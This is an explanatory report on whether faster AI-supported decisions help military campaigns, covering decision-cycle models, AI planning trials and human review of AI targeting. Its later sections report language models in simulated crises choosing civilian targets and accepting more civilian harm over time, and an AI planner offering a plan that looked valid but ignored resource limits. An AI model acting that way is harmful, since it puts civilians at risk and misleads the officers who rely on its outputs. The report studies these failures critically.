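*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-military experiment that separated failures caused by slow decisions from those caused by poor ones. The experiment used a first-person shooting game that keeps running while the player thinks. A simple script given the enemies' exact positions played well, and a small AI model trained to imitate it played less well.

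To find out why, the researchers reran the script, making it wait before every decision for as long as the AI model's server took to answer. The accuracy the script lost by waiting was due to delay, and the remaining gap between the delayed script and the AI model was due to the model's worse decisions. On one computer, delay lowered shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions lowered it by another 6.3 to 8.6. On a second computer, which almost never missed a step of the game, delay did not reduce accuracy, but worse decisions still lowered it by 5.6 points. More training improved the model's decisions but could not make it answer faster.

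The team also simulated a conveyor belt that required a decision about each part within 400 milliseconds. Past that limit, the quality of the decisions made no difference, as with the staff that took an hour over the missile. The game involved one program and no thinking opponent, so the percentages can't be applied to a war. The method could still help a headquarters that keeps losing to a faster enemy work out whether speed is the reason. If its staff would have lost even with the enemy's speed, buying faster software will not help them.

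### A mathematical model of a decision lead

In *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023) tried to calculate the value of a lead in the decision cycle. Their model combines equations for combat losses with equations for decision-making.

In the combat equations Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side loses troops at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers multiplied by the effectiveness of each enemy soldier. Two forces are evenly matched if they shrink by the same percentage at every moment and so run out together. This happens when effectiveness × numbers² is the same for both, a result known as the square law. A force with twice as many soldiers can therefore match an enemy whose soldiers are each four times as effective.

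Ahern and colleagues represented decision-making with the Kuramoto–Sakaguchi model, which describes how linked oscillators synchronise. Each decision-maker is like a clock hand, and one lap is one full decision cycle. Decision-makers each have a natural speed, but they are also pulled towards their colleagues' positions and try to stay a chosen angle ahead of their enemy counterparts.

The two sets of equations meet in a single formula. A force's total effectiveness is the effectiveness of its weapons multiplied by its organisational effectiveness, Ω:

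Ω = O(1 + sin Δ)/2

- **Ω** runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of its weapons' power that the force manages to use.
- **O** is the force's internal coordination. It is 1 if all the decision-makers are at the same point in the cycle and 0 if they are spread evenly around it.
- **Δ** is the force's lead, the angle between its average position in the cycle and the enemy's. It is negative for the force that is behind.
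- **sin Δ** turns that angle into a number between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts this to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose both sides have equal weapons and full coordination, and one leads by 30 degrees. This is a twelfth of a cycle, or five minutes if the cycle lasts an hour. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, so organisational effectiveness is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 for the faster side and (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 for the slower side. Each soldier on the faster side is therefore three times as effective as one on the slower side. By the square law, the slower side needs √3 times as many troops for parity, or about 1,730 for every 1,000.

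The faster side can lose this advantage through poor coordination. If coordination among its decision-makers weakens until O falls to one third, its effectiveness drops to 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.25, the same as the slower side's.

| Lead of the faster side | Its coordination | Its effectiveness | Slower side's effectiveness | Numbers the slower side needs for parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
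| 10° | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.19 times |
| 30° | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.73 times |
| 30° | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.34 times |
| 30° | ⅓ | 0.25 | 0.25 | Equal |
| 90° | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | No number is enough |

The advantage shrinks once the lead passes 90 degrees, or a quarter of a lap, and is zero at half a lap. A force three quarters of a lap ahead on a circle is in the same place as one a quarter of a lap behind.

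These calculations hold O and Δ fixed, but in the full model both change during the battle. More importantly, the formula assumes that a lead makes a force more effective, so the model can show what would follow from that assumption but cannot prove that the faster decider wins.

The size of the benefit is also an assumption. *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022), by a team that overlaps with Ahern's, uses (2 + sin Δ)/2 in a related model. With that formula, a 30-degree lead gives the faster side 1.25 and the slower side 0.75, so the faster side is 1.67 times as effective instead of three times. Neither formula comes from measurements of real headquarters.

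Real battles also fit the square law loosely at best. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, cites a finding by Biddle that since 1900 the larger force has won only about 60% of the time, and the more technologically advanced force about half the time. Other factors must therefore often outweigh numbers, and decision speed is one of many candidates.

### What happened in the simulations

In the first of three scenarios, Ahern and colleagues gave each side 2,100 troops, the same weapons and 21 decision-makers. Blue's decision-makers formed a strict hierarchy, in which each superior had four subordinates. Red's were linked at random and had more links than Blue's. Their natural decision speed was also about 10% higher on average. Red won under a wider range of settings, which the researchers attribute mainly to its better-connected network.

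Despite its slower decision-makers, Blue still won when it aimed to stay 45 degrees ahead and Red aimed for only 30. Putting the scenario's numbers into the paper's formula gives Blue a lasting lead of about two degrees. When equal forces fight to the end, even that small a lead is enough to win, but Red could have offset it with about 3% more troops.

When both sides aimed to be 90 degrees ahead, they kept overtaking each other, and Red won because it got ahead first and did more damage early. In general, the lead in this model settles only if the two sides respond to each other strongly enough to offset the difference in their natural speeds. A much faster side can fail to hold a lead because it keeps lapping its opponent, so its advantage comes and goes.

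The researchers then let casualties affect decision-making. In one version, a force that took losses became less able to keep up with the enemy's decisions. This change helped Red, and for some of Red's settings, Blue lost whatever it did. In the battle Blue had won with its 45-degree aim, it now stayed barely ahead for most of the fighting, then fell behind and collapsed.

In another version, a force that took losses tried harder to stay ahead. This made the contest more even, but in one battle it ruined Red. Its decision-makers concentrated so much on the enemy that their coordination with one another briefly fell almost to zero. In a real headquarters, this would be like each unit reacting instantly to whatever is in front of it while nobody coordinates them.

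The second scenario added movement. Two identical forces each had three units in contact with the enemy and most of their strength in reserve, so they had to bring the reserves forward before the front units' strength ran out. Some internal coordination helped by speeding up the reserves, but too much hurt because the front units waited for the other units instead of keeping ahead of the enemy. In one set of runs where Red's units did not coordinate, Blue did best with an internal coupling strength of 0.6 and began to lose above 1.

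In the third scenario both sides had 13,750 troops, but Red put 2,750 at each of five points where Blue had only 500. Blue had the rest of its force spread over 45 other places and had to move it to the fighting. With enough coordination Blue could win, and in a small range of settings it won even with slightly weaker weapons. Letting Blue move troops 5, 10 and then 15 times as fast did not widen that range much. With a large enough improvement in weapons, however, Blue always won in the end.

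McLennan-Smith and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their Blue side could survive with more than half its resources despite weaker combat power if it decided faster and tried to stay ahead. With equal combat power, Blue could also win while deciding more slowly, as long as it aimed to be ahead. But Blue replaced its losses faster in these runs, and Red never tried to get ahead. A real opponent would try, so the results probably overstate Blue's chances.

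### Criticism of the decision cycle as a theory of victory

Many of Boyd's admirers think the emphasis on speed misses his main point, which was orientation, or how a side makes sense of what it observes. Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, gives the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example in *Speed versus Quickness*. The Allies led the German high command to expect the invasion at Calais, and by reading German codes they could check that the Germans believed it. According to Spinney, German units in the field reacted faster than Allied ones. But Hitler and the high command held back their armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure the beaches. Six months later the Germans planned their Ardennes offensive over land lines that the Allies could not monitor, and the attack took the Allies by surprise.

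Spinney argues that Boyd would have called the Allies "quicker" because they controlled the pace of events, even though their decision cycles were slower. That reading saves the theory, but if the quicker side is by definition the one that holds the initiative, no battle could show that quickness fails to bring the initiative. The Marine Corps's claim about completing the cycle faster is cruder, but it can be tested, and Normandy is evidence against it.

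Speed can also make a mistake worse. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) warns that faster processing may only hasten a bad decision if the information is poor or the interpretation wrong. It compares this to a dancer who has lost their balance and needs to stop before getting back in time with the music. In the fleet example, a fast wrong reaction can be worse than none, because ships that stay in port are four hours from the convoy, while ships that have sailed four hours in the opposite direction are eight hours from it. Sailing out and back adds 480 minutes, whereas the software saves 58. On average, the staff's hour of thought saves time if it lowers the chance of a wrong turn by more than about 12 percentage points.

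The American advance on Baghdad in 2003 is evidence on the other side, because the attackers won despite having poor information. MIT Technology Review describes how a battalion commander named Marcone approached a vital bridge over the Euphrates with "zero information" about what was defending it. Iraqi forces ambushed the battalion repeatedly, but it took the bridge on 2 April. Two days later, American troops seized Baghdad's airport. In RealClearHistory's *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (2025), an officer who led a platoon in the same advance credits the victory to speed, initiative and sustained shock, not advanced sensors. But the Americans were fighting a much weaker army, and the same gamble might have failed against a stronger one.

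Another criticism is that armies do not go round a loop at all. Richards quotes Jim Storr, a British officer, who pointed out that a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently 24 to carry it out. Its decision cycle should therefore last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr argued that they observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions only now and then. He concluded that the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle is "deeply flawed".

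If Storr is right that the steps overlap, adding up their times overstates the delay caused by a slow decision. The fleet with the slower staff could set sail towards the convoy's likely position while the staff were still deliberating. It would then arrive after 270 minutes, two minutes before the fleet that waited for its software, unless the staff decided to send it somewhere else. The steps cannot overlap this way in the missile case, because a ship cannot partly launch an interceptor before the decision is made.

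Richards replies that Storr is criticizing something other than Boyd's theory. Boyd never drew the loop as a simple circle and never claimed that going round it faster gave a decisive advantage. Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War* also calls the usual reading incomplete, and Tremblay, a Marine officer, complains in *Shaping and Adapting* that it has led to too much emphasis on absolute speed. The reply is fair to Boyd, but it does not help a force that has already built its doctrine or software around the simpler version.

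Richards also explains that Boyd's diagram has a path straight from orientation to action because going through every stage in turn is too slow and too easy to disrupt. People can skip the stages if they have trained together and share an understanding of the situation. This is a problem for the Air Force's experiments with AI planning, because they measured how fast software could write explicit courses of action, which Boyd hoped well-trained units would often not need.

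Sometimes the better choice is to decide later. Richards notes that insurgents often slow a war down on purpose to create better conditions for future action. He also cites a study of car design in which a company finished sooner by delaying its decisions, because it never had to revise them. In *Gotta Go Fast*, Elkus (2019) recommends more generally taking risks when an action is easy to reverse and being careful when a wrong move could do serious harm. A commander can easily recall a drone sent to look at a convoy, but can't undo the sinking of a ship that turns out to be neutral.

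Speed matters least when deciding what a war is for. *The Weakness of OODA* (Cavanaugh, 2021) argues that the OODA loop is a tactical idea and that relying on it leads people to aim for speed and overlook their other options. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* proposes that strategists replace the loop with one that starts with discovery and design, because their work depends more on understanding the right problem than on deciding quickly.

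Even cyber operations, in which physical action takes almost no time, slow down at this level. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) attributes the delay to the many people with a stake in the outcome, whose aims may conflict, change or remain unspoken. Even handing these decisions to a machine far more capable than a person might not remove the delay, because the machine would still have to find out what those people wanted.

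## Which campaign decisions can AI speed up?

The headquarters running the campaign for the port lets its subordinate units choose most targets, routes and firing times. It makes a few larger decisions itself, and each includes some work that a computer can do faster than a staff.

| Decision | What software can work out quickly | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Main effort: land in the north or the south | Travel times, supply needs and likely opposition on each route | Which objective may suffer so that the other succeeds |
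| Sequence: cut the bridge before or after the landing | Clashes between tides, fuel, aircraft and satellite passes | Which effects are worth waiting for |
| Reserves: when to send them in | Where they can be, and how soon | Whether to hold them back for a danger that may never come |
| Acceptable risk: how close to the ally's border to strike | The chance that a missile goes astray | How much danger of a wider war the government will accept |
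| When to stop | Remaining fuel, ammunition and strength | Whether the gains so far are enough |

The decisions also affect one another. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, points out that reinforcing one line of operations may bring a local success but exhaust the force too early elsewhere. Waiting preserves combat power but gives up tempo and initiative. Better software can estimate how many days and casualties each option would involve. But estimates can't determine how much delay to accept to save lives, because that depends on what the government wants from the war.

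C2COE, the NATO centre that distinguishes speed from tempo, accepts that AI-supported kill chains can now be completed in near real time, but sees no gain from faster decisions at the operational level. This is often true of decisions about the main effort. For example, a commander gains nothing by choosing a landing beach at ten in the morning instead of noon if the ships have to wait for a tide later in the week.

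Faster staff work can help a campaign even where a faster decision would not, because it leaves the commander more time to decide. Suppose an enemy garrison will overrun a beachhead in 30 hours, and the reserves need 24 hours to get there. The headquarters has six hours to analyse the situation and decide whether to send them. If the staff take five hours over the analysis, the commander has one hour to decide, but if they take two, the commander has four. The commander can use the extra three hours to think or to wait for another drone pass.

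C2COE has also published conclusions from one of its conferences that describe NATO's command structures as too slow and hierarchical and recommend decentralising decisions.

### Planning at US Forces Japan

The most detailed account of language models in real campaign planning is *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026). Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, the American headquarters in that country, describes a staff that used the models daily. The planners mostly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a military data and planning platform. They also tried models from OpenAI and others.

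US Forces Japan keeps forces ready for war, manages an alliance, carries out policy and conducts diplomacy, often all at once. Different authorities assign these jobs and judge them by different measures. The planners wanted a single account of the command's roles, missions and functions that would connect all its tasks.

The models produced many frames that were orderly and easy to defend, but each failed somewhere, usually because it favoured one role and subordinated another. A frame built around readiness for war, for instance, would make diplomacy a supporting task, which is wrong in a week when the alliance itself is in trouble. In Denzel's view, the frames failed because the mission had no single logic to find, not because of the prompts or the data, and staff can miss this when a model applies doctrine neatly.

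The failures were useful because a new frame took so little work that the planners could try several, see where each one failed and ask why. They eventually recommended that the commander stop looking for a single frame and accept three roles, each with its own missions and priorities. The staff reached this recommendation themselves, with help from the models.

Denzel worries that staffs will accept an AI-generated plan as a substitute for a decision, and has seen some do so. Language models tend to produce balanced plans, with evenly weighted objectives, symmetrical lines of effort and long lists of tasks. Writing plans by hand forced people to dwell on the difficult parts, but now a polished plan can exist before anyone has decided what to give up. Denzel concludes that as drafting gets faster, commanders and staffs should slow down where objectives conflict. Staffs should also show the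 commander where each generated frame fails, in a form that others can check later.

This is one planner's peacetime experience, without timings or a comparison group. A headquarters with six hours to save a beachhead cannot spend long weighing competing views of what it is trying to achieve.

A language model will rank objectives if asked, and the ranking may be sensible, so Denzel's statement that algorithms cannot set priorities also needs qualifying. But the ranking has no authority until a commander adopts it and answers for the result, even if the model were much better. M.L.R. Smith's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) leaves open whether AI might one day exercise strategic judgement itself, but argues that judgement becomes more important as analysis becomes abundant. NATO headquarters already have the tools to test this, since the alliance declared its own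 Maven system fully operational in August 2026, and some 550 people have used it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre.

### The case for faster planning

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) think the usual way of planning is the bottleneck. Staffs try to predict the enemy's actions well in advance because they have little ability to replan once the fighting starts. Liikola and Blomvall want to change this with multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and exchange results. One program might track supplies while another simulates the enemy's response. They expect such systems to generate and assess thousands of courses of action in real time, so that planning is continuous and objectives change with the situation.

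Liikola and Blomvall's best example is Crimea. On 27 February 2014, Russian special forces without insignia seized the regional parliament, and Russia denied any involvement. More than two weeks later, Western news media were still calling the soldiers "armed gunmen" and "separatists". Russia held a rigged referendum within 19 days. Liikola and Blomvall blame the slow response on people's existing ideas of war, which did not include such an operation, and suggest that AI agents might have recognised it earlier.

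That is plausible, because the slow step was orientation. A program that listed a disguised invasion among the possible explanations on the first morning might have saved days. But nobody has tested this, and a correct explanation would not have settled whether Western governments should risk a war with Russia.

The paper concedes that a system could adjust tactics during combat only with "sufficient authorization", that too much autonomy could obscure who is accountable, and that people still have to verify the information. It cites research on emergency response in which teams with AI had better shared awareness and worked more efficiently than all-human teams, although their members felt they shared less understanding. Constantly shifting objectives would also be a problem for a campaign. If crews have already loaded ships for a southern beach, AI may produce a new plan for a northern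 landing in seconds, but the plan may still take days to carry out.

Other advocates of AI want fewer people in the headquarters. An essay from American University (2025) argues that staffs have grown to handle air, space and information warfare, and that extra people now add little except coordination problems. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, claim that AI cuts decision time from days to minutes. They compared three designs for a smaller staff and judged the one they call "Adaptive" the most effective and resilient. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military, so the claim needs independent support.

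Richards and Arrington (2026) are more selective in *The Machine Staff*. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates and answers for that information. They would start with the running estimate, each section's continually updated judgement of what the force can do. They also warn that spare people help a headquarters survive. A staff of specialists with no deputies may stop working if jamming cuts the network or a section loses its chief mid-crisis. They want the Pentagon to try the idea in one designated headquarters first.

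### Trials with AI staffs

An experiment at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College gives an idea of how much labour AI could save. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two students who used AI agents. Both teams did mission analysis, the second step in the Army's planning process, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits and risks and assesses the enemy before writing courses of action. One agent covered the whole operation, another covered intelligence, a third combined their results and a fourth wrote the briefing.

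The 14 students took about five hours, and the pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents. Elapsed time fell by a factor of about 2.5, and labour fell from about 70 person-hours to 4.

The two briefings were not equally good, however. Weist and Kepley rated the AI team's briefing 60% equivalent to the human team's, or 90% without the slides that depended on visuals, because the agents could describe a map but not draw one. These scores measure resemblance, so they don't reflect improvements such as the agents' problem and mission statements, which Weist and Kepley thought were clearer than the students'. The AI briefing also lacked elements such as risk assessments, because the instructions had gaps. A commander who received it would have saved three hours but lacked some of the material for a decision that only a commander can make.

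Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a more modest gain, a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time", and cites work with the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, the figure comes from a test by an unnamed research organisation in which teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. That would be a good result for mission analysis, but the advertisement applies the figure to planning as a whole. If "36% faster" means 36% less time, the students' five hours would have become three hours and 12 minutes.

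Time saved by having AI draft a plan can be lost later in correcting it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) watched two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025, which they describe in *AI Command and Staff*. In a game about the Pacific, a team of officers asked Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The officers noticed half an hour into play, and one still answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost.

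In the other exercise, students had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's initial recommendation. Neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take the software's omission as evidence that generative AI is by design unable to reason about situations without precedent, though they call their evidence anecdotal. The exercise cannot support such a broad claim, because the scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students missed it too, and one omission by a 2024 model is weak evidence about what later models can do.

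### What a generated plan leaves out

Researchers have mostly tested software that writes courses of action on easier problems than a campaign. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts of military doctrine and had it plan an attack in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The attackers had 16 units against 17 and had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective on the far side. The model wrote plans in seconds, and a final plan took a few minutes, including time for a commander's comments. Goecks and Waytowich report that it produced sound plans faster than a human expert and earlier AI methods.

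The game required few of the decisions that occupy a campaign headquarters. Each unit received one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. It followed that command until the battle ended or a new plan arrived. There was no command to wait for another unit, stay in reserve or stop. The defenders moved to fixed positions at three crossings and fired when someone came within range. The human feedback was also scripted, with the same two corrections for every plan.

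The scoring was simple as well. A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or driven back across a bridge. Suppose two plans both bring all 16 units across and take the objective:

- Plan A destroys all 17 defenders and loses eight units: 160 + 170 − 80 = 250 points.
- Plan B surrounds the defenders so that most give up, destroys five and loses one unit: 160 + 50 − 10 = 200 points.

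Plan A scores 50 points higher than Plan B, although Plan B leaves seven more units for the next battle. The scoring suits a mission to destroy every defender, but it would mislead a headquarters that needed those units the following week.

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares this scoring to the body counts that American forces used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the numbers to please their superiors, and the totals did not show how determined the enemy was. In a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. Gallitelli also objects that the planner knew the position of every unit and met no friction, the accidents and confusion that spoil plans in war. A plan that is excellent under those conditions can fail in a real war.

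Gallitelli still sees a large benefit, because staffs usually take hours or days to develop courses of action and can compare only two or three, while a program can offer dozens with different routes, risks and priorities. *IFPV* (2026) describes a newer planner that tests each plan against a reactive enemy in a simulation where hits are random and units suppress one another's fire. This addresses the criticism about passive defenders, but somebody still has to decide which results count as success.

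A 2022 American military wargame suggests how much that choice can matter. Marco Lyons, who planned for the American-led side, describes it in War on the Rocks' *Decline of Operational Art* (2025). In the game, set in 2034, China had conquered Taiwan two years earlier and had now invaded the Philippines. The American-led side had strong air and naval forces but lost decisively. Its planners spread those forces over several poorly connected efforts, striking first from the air, then with ships, then with submarines. They never agreed on where a concentrated attack would hurt the invasion most.

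Lyons thinks AI could help with such problems. In an invented example, software compares supplies, sensors and the arrival of bridging equipment, and finds a 12-hour window in which a river crossing is most likely to succeed. Software could greatly shorten this work, which involves sequencing thousands of interacting details. It would help less if the planners had not yet decided the purpose of the crossing.

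Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, doubt that better use of the standard method would have been enough. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes several traditions of campaign planning. American and British planners tend to break the enemy down into capabilities and weaknesses to find its centre of gravity, the source of its power. The German tradition relies on commanders who recognise an opening during the fighting and concentrate their forces there. Soviet planners sought steady pressure through the whole depth of the enemy's forces, until the enemy could no longer recover.

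AI tools fit the first of these best because they are good at mapping networks and finding patterns. Sookermany and Slensvik fear that planners who use them daily will come to notice mainly what the software can represent. In their own exercises, student teams that followed the standard procedure reached similar plans quickly. Several teams that spent longer on the problem, for example by asking how enemy leaders understood risk, reached very different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. Sookermany and Slensvik give no figures and do not show that the slower teams would have won. But if they are right, a tool that fills in the standard template in seconds removes the time a team might have used to notice that the template was wrong.

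### Cyber operations as a test

Cyber operations still involve delays, even though no troops or ships have to move. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argues that people still have to settle the aims and risks, however fast the technical work goes.

AI saves more time on long technical jobs, such as finding a vulnerability, reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program or writing a patch, than on quick steps such as scanning a network or changing a permission. The quick steps already take so little time that AI can hardly shorten them, and attackers sometimes go slowly on purpose to avoid detection.

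Suppose software finds a way into the occupied port's power grid overnight. Cutting the power would shut down the garrison's radars, but it would also stop the pumps in the city's hospital and reveal an entry point that the intelligence service wants to keep. The general wants the radars off before the landing, the intelligence chief wants to keep listening, and the foreign minister fears the blackout will spread across the ally's border. A program could list these objections in seconds, but the three would still have to agree on whether to cut the power.

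Lohn argues that the pace at this level depends mostly on how brazen an actor is and how willing it is to delegate. An opponent with the same software could therefore act sooner simply because it cares less about the hospital. Lohn draws these arguments from other writing on cyber conflict, not from measurements of how long operations take, and describes them as preliminary.

Faster technical work may also let leaders decide later. Lohn notes that if AI shortens a break-in, attackers have less need to plant destructive tools in advance and can wait until they want to use them. The government could then decide about the hospital in the week of the landing, when it would know whether the hospital still had patients, instead of months before.

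## What does human review catch, and what does the delay cost?

An officer who looks at the farmhouse before approving a shot at the rocket launcher makes the strike safer but delays it. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on how often the targeting software is wrong, how many of its errors the officer would notice, and how quickly the target loses its value. Nobody has measured all of these in a war, but rough numbers help show when the delay matters.

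### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose a force attacks 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target, the reviews take 500 hours of work. That requires 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, the reviews take about five and a half hours of work, which is less than one person's shift.

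Sixty-three people is not many for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day. Queues can be a bigger problem, because 21 reviewers on duty have almost no spare capacity. If targets arrive at random and review times vary widely around the 30-minute average, the standard queueing formula gives a long-run average wait of nearly three hours before a review starts. With 25 reviewers on duty, the wait falls to about two minutes. A headquarters that is four reviewers short might therefore blame human review for a delay that comes mostly from understaffing.

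Staff can also vet fixed targets, such as bridges, headquarters and radar sites, before the war, so not every strike needs a full review on the day. If 900 of the 1,000 targets have already been vetted and need only a two-minute check for recent changes, the day's review work falls from 500 hours to 80. The short check still matters, because a barracks that was empty in spring may house refugees by autumn.

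Faster targeting can also remove checks that nobody planned. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Most of the 2,000 were presumably not there to review targets, but anyone who handled a file had a chance to notice something odd in it.

### When is a check worth the delay?

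Review prevents harm when the software is wrong, and it loses military value when the software is right and the strike comes later than it could have. On average, it pays when

q·d·H > (1 − q)·(V(0) − V(t))

- **q** is the share of proposed targets that are errors.
- **d** is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.
- **H** is the harm done by striking one wrong target.
- **V(0)** is the value of striking a valid target at once, and **V(t)** is its value after a delay of t.

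Suppose 5% of targets are errors, reviewers catch 60% of them, and a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a valid one does good. For each target reviewed, review then prevents harm averaging 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 times the value of a valid target. If a target's value halves every 30 minutes, the average loss from delaying strikes on the 95% of targets that are valid reaches 0.6 after about 43 minutes, so any shorter review is worth the delay. If the value halves every 30 seconds, the limit is about 43 seconds.

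| Errors among targets | Share caught | Longest worthwhile delay if value halves every 30 minutes | If value halves every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 43 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5% | 30% | 16 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 5% | 10% | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 1% | 60% | 6 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 10% | 60% | No limit | No limit |

In the last row, errors do so much damage that losing every valid target would be better than striking without review. A bridge loses almost no value as a target during review, so even a reviewer who catches one error in a hundred may be worth waiting for.

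There are few public figures for q. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose language models that newer ones have since overtaken. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm in later turns of a crisis than in earlier ones. None of the models was adapted for military use, so the results are weak evidence about a fielded system, but they suggest that q can vary a lot between products and rise during a crisis.

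The formula also treats d and t as independent, although a shorter review catches less. It ignores that reviewers sometimes reject valid targets. If they reject one in five, the 43 minutes in the first row fall to about 34. The formula would also let enough military value outweigh any harm to civilians. The law doesn't allow that, and it requires attackers to take precautions to verify their targets, as *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* explains.

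### How many errors do reviewers notice?

Reviewers can fail by trusting a machine too much or too little. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) also blames an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call this kind of distrust algorithm aversion.

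Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time. With AI advice, the switching rate was about 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a moderate amount, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching was the right choice whenever the advice corrected a mistake, so these rates do not measure how many errors people caught.

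Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of cases and the survey group in 18.2%.

These figures give a rough value for d. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the test, 77% would at first have disagreed with a wrong recommendation. Subtracting the 8% who gave in leaves about 69% of errors caught. The public scored only 52% in practice, little better than chance, so the same calculation gives 34%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. They also show that a reviewer's skill at the task matters as much as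 resistance to the machine, because someone who makes the same mistake as the software will approve it even without automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion, meaning they rejected correct advice, in about 45% of trials. This is probably a large overestimate, because only about half the trials had correct advice, and people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figure makes more sense if it includes the many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

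The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been tested extensively, although the advice was equally likely to be wrong. Real software that has passed long tests should be wrong less often, but reviewers may then relax. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software. If q falls to 1% and reviewers relax and catch only one error in ten, the longest worthwhile delay is under a minute, even for a target whose value takes 30 minutes to halve.

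Participants in the test had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which many headquarters do not require. An officer who first sees a box labelled "launcher" may find it harder to recognise that the object inside it is a crane.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged strikes using a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though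 Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically obey a machine, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because they may reject more targets without rejecting the right ones. An officer who rejects a fifth of the software's targets at random will catch a fifth of its errors and lose a fifth of its valid targets. The participants also knew that nobody would die. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, so review may weaken as a war becomes more bitter.

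In an Australian team's study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on screen. The labels made no significant difference in either direction in simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes.

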